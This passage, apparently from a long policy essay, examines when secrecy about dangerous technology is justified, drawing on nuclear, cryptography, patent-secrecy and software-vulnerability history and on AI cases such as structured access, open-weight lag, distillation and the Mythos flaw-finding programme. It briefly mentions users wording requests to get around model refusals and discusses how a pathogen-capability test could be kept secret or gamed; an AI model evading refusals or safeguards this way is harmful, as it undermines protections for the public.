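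Structured access requires the developer to restrict what people do with the system, for example by checking who they are, monitoring their requests and refusing some of them. The developer also has to stop people from getting around these limits by modifying or reverse engineering the system. Both controls can fail. Users find wordings that get around a model's refusals, and a rival can collect a large number of answers and train an imitation on them. If someone steals the weights, structured access no longer works for that model.

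In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary for a research blog, Shevlane presents structured access as a way out of the dilemma AI labs face in deciding how to share a model. Structured access can also give outsiders knowledge. A developer could let researchers examine a model's internal workings on the developer's own computers, where they would learn far more than an ordinary customer without getting a copy. Kokotajlo's plan to let ten thousand researchers use a company's internal models is an ambitious version of this. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to offer Mythos only to selected organisations was a much narrower version.

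Structured access, however, leaves the developer in control of who gets access. If a company can choose its own examiners and cancel their access after an unfavorable report, its conditions become the kind of secret rule Thompson wanted to exclude. The conditions for granting and revoking access would therefore have to be public.

### Sorting a pathogen test

Suppose a government requires AI companies to test whether a new model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. If the model outperforms trained virologists on a set of laboratory problems, the company may offer it only with strong safeguards and may not publish the model's weights. Gutmann and Thompson's conditions suggest the following division.

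| Item | Public or secret | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| That a threshold exists, and what it is | Public | It is the rule that companies must obey |
| Who sets it | Public | People need to know whom to hold responsible |
| The kind of test | Public | Biologists can judge whether it measures anything useful |
| The questions | Secret | They may point to the hard steps, and a developer could train a model on them |
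| The score | Overall result public, breakdown secret | The total shows the level of risk, but the breakdown shows where the model helps most |
| The release decision | Public, with reasons | It is how officials or companies apply the rule |

The score is the hardest item to classify as public or secret. If virologists average 40 per cent and the model gets 62, publishing both figures reveals that the model has passed the threshold. Adding that it did especially well on one laboratory technique would show an attacker what to ask it about. Even the total is an attention hazard, because it shows attackers which model to misuse. That may be acceptable for a model that the company runs itself and can restrict, but it is much worse for one whose weights are already public. This is a reason to run the test before release.

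Keeping the questions secret also keeps part of the rule secret. Whoever writes the questions can loosen the standard without changing the published text, by making them harder so that every model scores lower. Setting the threshold relative to virologists helps, because harder questions should lower the virologists' scores too. Officials could also publish a digital fingerprint of the question set beforehand, so that an approved checker could later confirm that nobody had swapped the questions.

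The public can never fully review the questions, because the biology in them may stay dangerous. Officials could release a few harmless questions as samples, but people would have to trust that the samples resembled the rest.

A company might also test a model, get an alarming score and then keep the model for its own use. If the rule required publication only when a model was released, outsiders might never learn that this one existed. To prevent such a deep secret, the rule would have to make companies report the result even if they never released the model.

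### Who guards the line

Every entry in that table depends on somebody who has seen the material and judged what its disclosure would do. Sagar thinks such schemes fail at this step. Nobody can work out in public how much harm a disclosure would cause, because doing so would disclose the information. Democracies therefore leave the judgment to the executive, the branch they suspect of abusing secrecy. He compares this to "asking the suspect to provide the evidence".

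Sagar thinks that requiring officials to give reasons does not solve this. Sometimes admitting that a secret exists would ruin it, and the executive also decides when that is the case. If citizens insist on reasons anyway, they may get only very general ones.

Citizens could send legislators or judges to look for them. But these overseers largely see what the executive shows them, and most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee learned of President George W. Bush's warrantless wiretapping from the press. Sagar argues that if overseers had full access, citizens would have the same problem with them. A committee that guards secrets can't let each member publish whatever alarms him, so it has to decide by some rule such as a majority vote. A majority from the president's party may cover up for him, while one from the other party may leak to embarrass him, and citizens can't tell whether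 either has happened. In *Trump says that classified leaks are devastating America* (2017), an article for The Monkey Cage, he writes that overseers in Congress almost always disagree about whether there has been wrongdoing, which leaves the public to decide whom to trust. His book *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) develops the same dilemma.

Later reviews depend on whether the government of the day is willing to open the files. Sagar therefore concludes that democracies rely heavily on leaks to expose abuses of secrecy, which makes oversight depend on private institutions and the character of individuals.

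Sagar's objection is strong, but one of his examples has since turned out less badly than he expected. He pointed to the US intelligence budget, whose total the government had refused to disclose for most of the previous half-century. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, had warned that releasing a single figure would start a debate that soon exposed the details. In 2007, the year Sagar's article appeared, Congress required the government to publish the total, and the government has done so every year since while keeping most of the breakdown secret. Congress was able to separate the total from the details without showing the public those details.

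Pozen's proposals also supply part of a reply. He accepts that an official might ignore a duty to disclose and never be caught. But the duty makes concealment illegal and therefore riskier, and involving people from several institutions makes a cover-up harder to agree on. Like most oversight, these measures should make abuse less common, but they can't assure citizens that nobody is abusing secrecy.

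Technology allows a further check that intelligence files don't, because a second laboratory can repeat a measurement, whereas only the government can say what is in its own archive. In the pathogen example, an independent group could use structured access to test the same model with its own secret questions. If the company reported that the model did worse than virologists and the group found that it did much better, the public would learn that something was wrong without learning any dangerous biology.

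The outside group would still need assurance that it was testing the model the company actually used, with the same safeguards and no special changes. It could not test a model the company had never told anyone about. In that case, as Sagar says, the public would probably depend on an employee willing to talk.

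## Does secrecy slow the spread of a technology, and what does it cost?

Hiding how a technology works is worthwhile only if it delays rivals long enough to be useful. Leopold Aschenbrenner hopes that secrecy about AI methods will protect an American lead over China, while Niels Bohr expected the American lead in nuclear weapons to be short whatever the government hid. The delay is the time between when a rival would have got the technology if everyone had published and when it actually did. Nobody can observe the first date, so historians and economists estimate it from leaks, independent discoveries and what happened when governments lifted old restrictions.

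### The Soviet bomb

Carnegie Corporation (1995), summarising David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, reports that Soviet researchers first learned from a 1940 New York Times article how far American and German work had advanced. In September 1941 a Soviet agent in London confirmed that Britain had decided to build a bomb. The most valuable source was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team who moved to Los Alamos in 1944. In June 1945 he gave the Soviets a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the United States was about to test.

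Soviet designers set out to copy the American atomic bomb with Stalin's full support and some of the best physicists in Europe. They still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it, as the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* Much of that time went on producing plutonium in a country that the war had wrecked.

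Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years for all the spies together. If these figures are right, the Soviet Union would have tested its first bomb in 1950 or 1951 without the spying, rather than in August 1949. Perfect secrecy about the design would then have extended the American monopoly from four years to five or six. But the figures are informed guesses, since nobody can know how long the Soviet programme would have taken without the spying.

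People who keep a secret may also overestimate how much it slows others. The Soviet test came in half the time that American intelligence had predicted, according to Houghton. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts that Arthur Compton, who had directed the Chicago laboratory during the war, told a reporter in 1948 that he would not be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970. He thought 1952 was the earliest possible date. This error came partly from ignorance about Soviet uranium supplies, not only from faith in secrecy.

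### A bomb design from open sources

In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from published literature alone, to test what a country could do without spies. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn later left. The National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records, explains that the physicists received clearances because any design they produced would be Restricted Data, but they had to avoid classified information while they worked. They could communicate with the committee supervising them only in writing, so that its members' facial expressions wouldn't reveal anything.

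The Nth Country Experiment, as the laboratory called it, took about three years of work in total. By the end of 1966 the physicists had a bomb design detailed enough for a machine shop to build from. The laboratory's experts told them the bomb would have exploded with a force of the same order as Hiroshima's. It would have been too big for a missile but small enough for a truck or an aeroplane.

This is strong evidence that by the mid-1960s secrecy could not keep the basic design from a capable country, but weaker evidence about anyone else. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also had the laboratory's computers and, unlike the Manhattan Project scientists, knew from the start that a bomb was possible. They built nothing, and an appendix to their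 report estimated that a plant to make the plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year, and need a staff of several hundred.

The Energy Department still withholds the list of publications the physicists used. The publications were all public, but a list of the useful ones would save a new team time.

In 1979, in *United States v. The Progressive*, the government sued to stop a small political magazine from printing an article on the general principle of the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, had worked out the principle from published sources and interviews. In March a federal judge blocked publication under the law on Restricted Data. He did not think a reader could build a bomb from the article, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles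 Hansen, another amateur, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November.

The court order delayed Morland's article by about eight months and made it famous. The value of that delay is hard to judge. The public record doesn't link any country's hydrogen bomb to the article, but a country also needs a working fission bomb and a great deal of engineering before it can build one. The case is better evidence of how easily outsiders can rediscover a general idea than of how much that idea helps them.

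### What a blueprint leaves out

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers and concluded that much of the designers' knowledge was tacit, meaning that, like knowing how to ride a bicycle, it can't be fully written down and has to be learned through practice. MacKenzie and Spinardi think this is partly why copying the American bomb took so long. Britain had the same trouble, even though several of its scientists had worked on the original.

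The historian Michael Aaron Dennis collected more cases in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, written for a CIA journal. He writes that the designers at Livermore, which opened in 1952, could read everything Los Alamos had written, but their first two tests failed. One did not even knock down the tower that held the device. The comparison is imperfect because Livermore was deliberately trying new designs and materials. Pakistan is a better example. According to press reports, China gave it a bomb blueprint in 1982, along with enough enriched uranium for two weapons, and Dennis thinks the gift hardly sped up the Pakistani programme. He thinks a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme but doesn't stop it.

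Some of the delay that people credit to secrecy therefore probably comes from the difficulty of the work. Declassifying a design would give away less than it might seem, and a government may lose more by letting experienced designers leave for another country, even if it guards the drawings. Iran, for example, seems to have hired a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers about detonators.

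Tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle to someone who will accept a crude result. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that people prepared to take short cuts might build a simple nuclear device fairly quickly. The obstacle also shrinks as manufacturers build skills into machines. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory needed one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. An AI model with downloadable weights is an extreme case, because a user needs almost none of the skill that went into training it. A research paper describing a training method is more like a bomb blueprint, since the reader still has to make the method work.

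The value of keeping a design secret depends on what else a rival lacks. The Soviet Union in 1945 had no plutonium, so having the design saved it only part of the time it needed. A terrorist group that had stolen enough plutonium would lack only the design and the skill to build it. Secrecy about weapon designs may therefore be most useful against small groups, even though governments have usually defended it as protection against rival states.

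### Ideas that others rediscover

Cryptography depends little on materials or manufacturing, so an idea stays secret only until someone steals it or discovers it independently. Around 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, realised that two people could communicate in secret without first sharing a key. In the system now called public-key cryptography, anyone can lock a message with a published key, but only the recipient has the separate key that unlocks it. Ellis could not find a practical method, but his colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973. Malcolm Williamson found another technique, for agreeing on a shared key, in 1974, and GCHQ kept all of this work secret.

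American academics who knew nothing about the British work published the same ideas. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described key agreement in 1976, and three researchers at MIT came up with the equivalent of Cocks's method in 1977. GCHQ's lead was two to four years for the working methods and about six for the general idea. The agency did not reveal that it had been first until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

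Britain gained very little from the secrecy, since GCHQ appears to have made little practical use of the methods in those years. The secrecy did the public little harm, but only because the Americans soon discovered the methods themselves. A twenty-year delay would have been expensive, because public-key cryptography later made it possible to shop and bank safely online.

Another secret from the same period lasted much longer. By 1974, IBM researchers designing an American encryption standard had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers. They kept it quiet after talking to the National Security Agency. Two Israeli cryptographers published it in 1990.

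Secrets in cryptography may have lasted so long partly because few outsiders were working on it in the 1970s. Suppose a team working alone would take twenty years on average to have a certain idea. With four teams working independently, the average wait for the first success is five years, and with forty it is six months. Assuming independence is too simple, but the example suggests why a secret should not last as long in a crowded field like AI as in a small one.

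### Eleven thousand secret patents

The best quantitative evidence comes from the Second World War, when the US patent office ordered inventors to keep over 11,000 patent applications secret, about one in every 25. The orders covered fields including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber, and in the most affected fields more than half of all applications became secret at the height of the war. Recipients could not appeal. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses these orders to study how secrecy affects invention. The government lifted nearly all the orders together on 30 November 1945, which makes their effects much easier to study than those of orders that end one by one.

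Gross found 8,475 of the secret applications in the archives of wartime agencies and matched 6,353 of them to patents granted by 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents because the government kept those secret after the war. He compared the secret patents with 13,131 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but let through. Comparing them with ordinary patents would be misleading because officials had picked out important inventions (the secret patents eventually received over one and a half times as many citations as typical ones).

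He first looked at whether firms and other patent owners kept patenting in the fields where they had received secrecy orders. He compared owners by how many of their wartime applications in a field became secret, and included only those with at least one secrecy order and at least one prewar patent in that field. The table gives the estimated change since the early 1930s in the chance that an owner patented in the field at all, comparing an owner whose wartime applications there all became secret with one for whom almost none did.

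| Patent owners | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27 points | −30 points | −25 points |
| Without wartime government research contracts | −40 points | −38 points | −26 points |
| Small (under 20 patents before 1940) | −67 points | −65 points | −40 points |
| With government research contracts | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

These effects are very large, but they came mainly from owners whose applications in a field were mostly made secret. An owner with one order among many applications probably changed little. The estimate for small owners is also less certain than it looks, because their patenting may have started to fall in the late 1930s, before any secrecy orders were issued.

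Owners who stopped patenting may have kept inventing and held the results as trade secrets. But small firms reacted most, even though large firms find it easier to switch to trade secrets, so Gross thinks the owners did less research instead. This inference is reasonable, though patent data can't confirm it.

He then looked at later inventions that built on the secret ones. A patent application from 1940 might have been secret for five years, while one from 1945 was secret for a few months at most. If secrecy holds back later work, the older secret patents should have been cited less, compared with other patents from the same year and field. Among owners without government contracts, secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely ever to be cited than patents that officials had considered for secrecy but not made secret, although this estimate is only marginally significant.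 For patents from 1945, the difference was about 13 percentage points more favorable to the secret patents than it was for 1940. Patents that escaped secrecy showed no such trend, and neither did owners' citations of their own earlier work, which secrecy should not affect.

The missing citations were mostly from patents filed three or four years after the secret one. Inventors who filed later cited secret and non-secret patents about equally. Secrecy seems to have delayed other people's work by a few years without permanently suppressing the ideas. Gross found no effect for government contractors, who could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers.

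His evidence on commercial use came from only one company, the chemical manufacturer Du Pont. He searched five of its product catalogues for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patent titles. About 10 per cent of the terms from non-secret patents appeared in a typical catalogue, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference had gone. Other firms worried about losing foreign markets, and National Cash Register risked losing its British patent rights because an American order stopped it from pursuing an application there.

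Gross also tested whether the information stayed secret. He traced new technical words from wartime patent titles through the text of other patents and Google's scanned books. Words from secret patents were no more common than words from other patents until 1945, when their use jumped and stayed high. The examples in a shorter account of the study include "radar", "fission" and "penicillin" (Gross).

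He concludes that the policy worked as intended, but this part of the study is weaker than the rest. The end of the war made radar and the atomic bomb famous, so people would have written about them more in 1945 even if the patent office had never issued an order. Wartime censorship and classification had also kept the same words out of print. Words from patents that officials had considered and chosen not to keep secret did not show the same increase, but those inventions were generally less important. The absence of these words from American books is also weak evidence of what Germany knew. Germany had its own radar, for example, and did not need an American patent to build it.

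Gross has much better evidence that secrecy slowed American engineers than that it slowed the enemy. This is a problem for supporters of secrecy, because American engineers obeyed the orders and had no spies, so they were the easiest people to keep information from.

The war also limits how far the results apply today. Patent applications fell by nearly half by 1943 as firms turned to military production, and the government was eager to buy many of the secret inventions. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, so the overall damage to American invention may have been small. Modern orders are far rarer, at about one in 5,000 applications between 2005 and 2015, though agencies can keep renewing them each year. The results would matter most if the United States again used secrecy orders widely. In 2012 the patent office asked for comments on extending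 them to inventions that were important only for economic reasons.

### How long an AI lead lasts

In AI, the closest thing to a measured delay is the time open-weight models take to match the leading closed ones. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro in April to be about eight months behind the leading American models. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. For skills useful for hacking, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) gives a lag of four to seven months, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven.

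| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open models, general ability | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The measured gap depends heavily on which tests are used. DeepSeek's model looked only two months behind on the benchmarks the company chose to report. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that are not public, which developers can't train their models to pass. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern, with a gap of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. The longer figures are probably closer to the true gap in general ability.

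It is unclear whether the gap is closing. UK AISI now sees a narrower gap on hacking than the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's general measure of the gap has grown from three months in October 2025 to four (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The Chinese model Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was still well below the newest leading models at hacking in a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI (2026).

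These lags put a rough upper limit on how much secrecy about training methods now delays rivals. If an open model catches up eight months after a closed one comes out, the company's lead was eight months plus however long it used its model internally first. Secrecy accounts for only part of that lead, because better chips, more money and every other advantage also contributed. A particular technique may stay secret for much longer, but that matters little if rivals reach the same capability another way.

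Another way is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, of doing this with Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If he is right, a company can lose some of its lead through its own product even while its methods remain secret. The ceiling therefore applies only to models that rivals can use, and a company might keep its lead longer with a model it never releases.

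Computing power may matter more than secrets in developing the most advanced language models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of each model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning came from the amount of computing used to train it, from progress shared across the industry, and from lasting differences between developers. For the best models, computing accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance. The amount of computing used to train the top models grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while shared progress made training only 7.5 times more efficient.

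Developers' private advantages mattered much more for small models than for large ones. Among small models, the least efficient developer needed up to 61 times as much computing as the most efficient to get the same result. Secrecy about methods might therefore do more to keep cheap, capable models from spreading widely than to keep a rival state from reaching the frontier.

This doesn't refute Aschenbrenner. He thought stolen methods could be worth as much as a cluster ten times larger, and the differences between developers are large enough to make that believable. A Chinese company that can't buy more chips would value such a gain highly, even if most past progress came from computing. The method also has trouble detecting short-lived secrets, because it gives each developer one fixed advantage for the whole period. A trick that one company had for nine months would count mostly as unexplained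 variation, which made up between a third and a half of the total. The data also end in March 2025, which makes them old for a field that changes as fast as AI.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that smaller developers eventually catch up because efficiency gains spread through the industry, but accepts that this would happen much more slowly if leading companies kept their discoveries secret. The delay would reassure someone who fears misuse but worry someone who fears a monopoly.

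### What would settle the question

The cases here probably make secrets look shorter-lived than they are, because historians can study only the secrets that have come out, such as those that spies stole or academics rediscovered. Two wartime patent applications on cryptography stayed secret until 2000, and nobody outside the government can count how many others are still secret.

AI companies could fix this for their own field by recording the date each discovered an important training method and depositing the record, sealed, with an outside body. Three years later, the body would ask the other developers when they first had the same method, and publish only the length of the gaps. Since the companies would list their secrets before knowing which ones would leak, the sample would include secrets that lasted. If the typical gap were three months, Aschenbrenner's plan would gain very little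 time against China. If it were two years, the case for guarding methods would be much stronger, and the lags in the table would mostly reflect rivals finding other routes. Researchers would also need to compare developers with similar amounts of computing power, to separate the effect of secrets from that of chips.

The government already has most of the data needed to test whether secrecy orders on patent applications slow the spread of inventions. When it lifts a modern secrecy order, economists could check whether anyone abroad had applied to patent the same invention while the order was in force. A foreign application would give a date by which the invention was known abroad. Finding few such applications would be less conclusive, because foreign governments might be keeping the same inventions secret too.

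## Does disclosure help attackers or defenders more?

Hiding a weakness from attackers usually means hiding it from people who could repair it. A secret that would last ten years may still be worth disclosing if defenders could then fix the problem in ten days. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, worked out what determines whether attackers or defenders gain more from publication. They considered only misuse, not other benefits of publishing such as economic growth, so they accepted that a paper that helps attackers a little might still be worth publishing.

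### What decides the balance

The effect of publishing depends on what each side would have learned anyway. If attackers could easily find a software flaw themselves, publishing it gives them little. Likewise, a warning doesn't help a company that already knows about the flaw.

Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Shevlane and Dafoe think publication helps people most in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, where they are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. A state weapons laboratory may not need the paper, and most people couldn't do anything with it. Who falls in this zone depends on what the author releases. An insight mainly helps experts, while finished code or a trained AI model helps people with less skill or money.

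Defenders gain only if a fix exists and can reach the people at risk. Shevlane and Dafoe's examples vary enormously in this respect.

| What someone publishes | Available fix | How the fix spreads |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in software | A patch, often within weeks | Over the internet, often automatically |
| A weakness in master-key locks (2003) | Giving up master keys | Building by building, at the owners' expense |
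| Research on making a dangerous virus | A vaccine for some viruses, but none for HIV | Person by person |
| Research on enriching uranium | Almost none | Shelters help a little, but nobody needs the research to build one |
| An AI system that imitates people | Often a change in social habits | Slowly, if at all |

They also reject the common excuse for publishing that another group will soon publish the same thing. They would rather researchers ask what policy the whole field should follow. That is sensible advice for a journal or a professional body, but a researcher who knows that a rival's paper comes out next week can't protect anyone by holding back her own.

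### Why AI differs from software

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text, but held back the largest version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. The company called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics also drew on that field, arguing that malicious people would build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them. Two master's students at Brown University made their own copy of GPT-2 and published it to show that holding it back was pointless.

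Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that these arguments carry over to AI, because software is unusually easy to fix. Attacks that use AI often exploit the way people deal with one another. For example, criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. That trick works because people recognise each other by voice, which a software patch can't change.

Software that detects AI-generated speech or text would help defenders, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and detecting fake voices might require monitoring everyone's calls. Large platforms such as Facebook employ many AI researchers, who could probably make the relevant discoveries without relying on published research. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would help attackers more than defenders in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer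 security.

Their argument still looks right for voice cloning. But one of the most worrying abilities of AI models in 2026 is finding flaws in software, which is comparatively easy to fix. The developer of such a model has to decide separately whether to disclose the flaws and whether to release the model. The customs of computer security work quite well for the flaws, because each one can be patched, but badly for the model, because anyone who has its weights can keep using it to find new flaws.

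### A flaw in 1,000 systems

Whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders more depends a great deal on how likely attackers are to find the secret themselves. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a flaw affects 1,000 computer systems. If someone discloses it, attackers hit 200 of them before the owners install a patch. If the finder keeps it secret, nobody installs a patch, and each year there is a 6 per cent chance that attackers find the flaw and hit all 1,000.

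After *t* years of secrecy, the expected number of systems hit is 1,000 × (1 − 0.94^*t*), which is 60 after one year, 116 after two and 200 after about 3.6. Keeping the secret for less than about 3.6 years therefore does less expected harm than disclosing it. If automated searching raised the chance of discovery to 50 per cent a year, the expected loss would reach 200 after about four months and 500 after a year.

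Security researchers mostly use a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the software's maker privately and publish the details later, commonly after 90 days. Suppose a patch is ready by then, so attackers hit only 50 systems after publication. At 6 per cent a year, the expected total is about 64 systems, compared with 200 from immediate disclosure. At 50 per cent a year, it is about 199, so waiting achieves almost nothing.

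The illustration overstates the harm from secrecy in one way, because attackers who find a flaw may quietly use it against only a few valuable targets. But it also understates the harm by assuming that attackers learn the secret only by discovering it themselves.

### Patches and rediscovery

Disclosure makes software companies fix flaws faster. The economist Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010) studied reports of flaws from the early 2000s and estimated that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given time.

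An earlier study by Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang (2006) found that when a company patched a flaw the public hadn't known about, attacks on it jumped and then gradually declined. This was probably because the patch showed attackers where to look, so even a company that publishes only a patch is disclosing something. AI may make this worse. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which weakens any agreement to keep the details quiet.

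The best-known estimate of how often people independently find the same software flaw comes from Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research organisation. They studied a private collection of more than 200 "zero-day" flaws, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. Other people had found about 0.87 per cent of them after 90 days, 5.7 per cent after a year and 40 per cent after 14 years, according to CyberScoop. On average, a flaw became public after 6.9 years.

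In presenting *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon defines the rediscovery rate as counting only flaws that others both discovered and disclosed. It excludes flaws that a foreign intelligence service finds and keeps for spying. The true rate is therefore higher by an unknown amount, and the missing cases matter most.

Three Harvard researchers got higher numbers from a set of more than 4,300 flaws. They first estimated that people independently find 15 to 20 per cent of flaws at least twice within a year (*Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, Lawfare). Two of them soon acknowledged two mistakes (Herr and Schneier, 2017, *What You See Is What You Get*). The revised version, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), put the overall rate at 12.7 per cent, with 10.8 per cent for Chrome and 21.9 per cent for Android. If attackers found flaws at the overall rate each year, the 3.6 years in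 the illustration would shrink to about 20 months.

Neither sample is representative. The Harvard group studied reported flaws in products that many researchers examine, while RAND studied flaws from a collection that its owners had kept private, perhaps because the flaws were hard to find. More than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the original disclosure, so researchers may often be looking in the same places at the same time. Both datasets also predate AI that can search for flaws on its own.

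### Flaws that the government keeps

When a US agency finds a software flaw, officials from several departments decide whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret for use in spying and cyberattacks. They do this through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. Under the charter, they should consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much intelligence it could bring. Some flaws do not go through this process, for example because of an agreement with a foreign partner.

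This is roughly what Dennis Thompson recommended, a public rule with secret details, but the public cannot tell how officials apply the rule. In 2025 the journalist Kim Zetter reported the government's first annual count, which showed that it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023. The government did not say how many it had kept secret.

RAND found a low rate of rediscovery, which favours keeping flaws secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose flaws from the National Security Agency's stockpile.

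The best-known case in which keeping a flaw secret went wrong involved EternalBlue, a tool the US National Security Agency built to exploit a flaw in Windows. According to press reports, the agency used it for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and in April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put the tool online. In May, malicious software called WannaCry used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. A month later, an attack called NotPetya, which the US government blamed on Russia, used the same tool and caused about $10 billion in damage.

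Nobody had to rediscover this flaw. The security company Symantec later reported that a hacking group linked to China had used versions of some of the agency's tools in 2016, perhaps after seeing them in an attack. Estimates of rediscovery leave out theft and copying, so they make secrecy look safer than it is, especially for a government that uses the flaws it keeps secret.

Microsoft's patch was two months old when WannaCry struck, and most of the infected computers ran a version of Windows that could have installed it. An earlier warning from the NSA would have given their owners years instead of weeks to install the patch. Some would still not have updated, so earlier disclosure would have reduced the damage without preventing it.

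### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. It restricted access to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. According to its launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company expected other developers to have similar models soon and wanted defenders to use this one first.

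The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. For flaws without a patch, Anthropic published only a digital fingerprint of the details.

Companies that could fix their own code made quick use of the model. Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model.

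Work on open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, has gone more slowly. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models find in it.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, checked or not | 5,087 |
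| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

By Anthropic's count, about one in eight of the reported flaws had a patch. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts far fewer patched flaws, 217. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, attributes the difference to what each side counts. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while Anthropic counted every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they answered the report. Anthropic's figure is the better measure of patches, but it doesn't show how many users have installed them.

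Many of the reports were also recent, so maintainers had probably had under two months to deal with them. In early September the ledger showed about 2,300 flaws reported to maintainers, less than half the November total.

The flaws may also be less serious than they first looked. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic withheld details and expected people to trust it. His complaint is fair, but publishing the details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. The fingerprints let outsiders check Anthropic's dates later, but until then they can't check how serious the flaws are.

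Finding flaws is now easier than dealing with the reports. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026), who maintains a program of over a million lines alone as a hobby, describes getting 372 reports from Anthropic's scanning service at one in the morning. All of them seemed accurate, and the project's policy promises to fix and disclose known flaws within 24 hours. Fixing flaws in a hurry can cause new problems. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) lists outages in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration that may have come from rushed patches.

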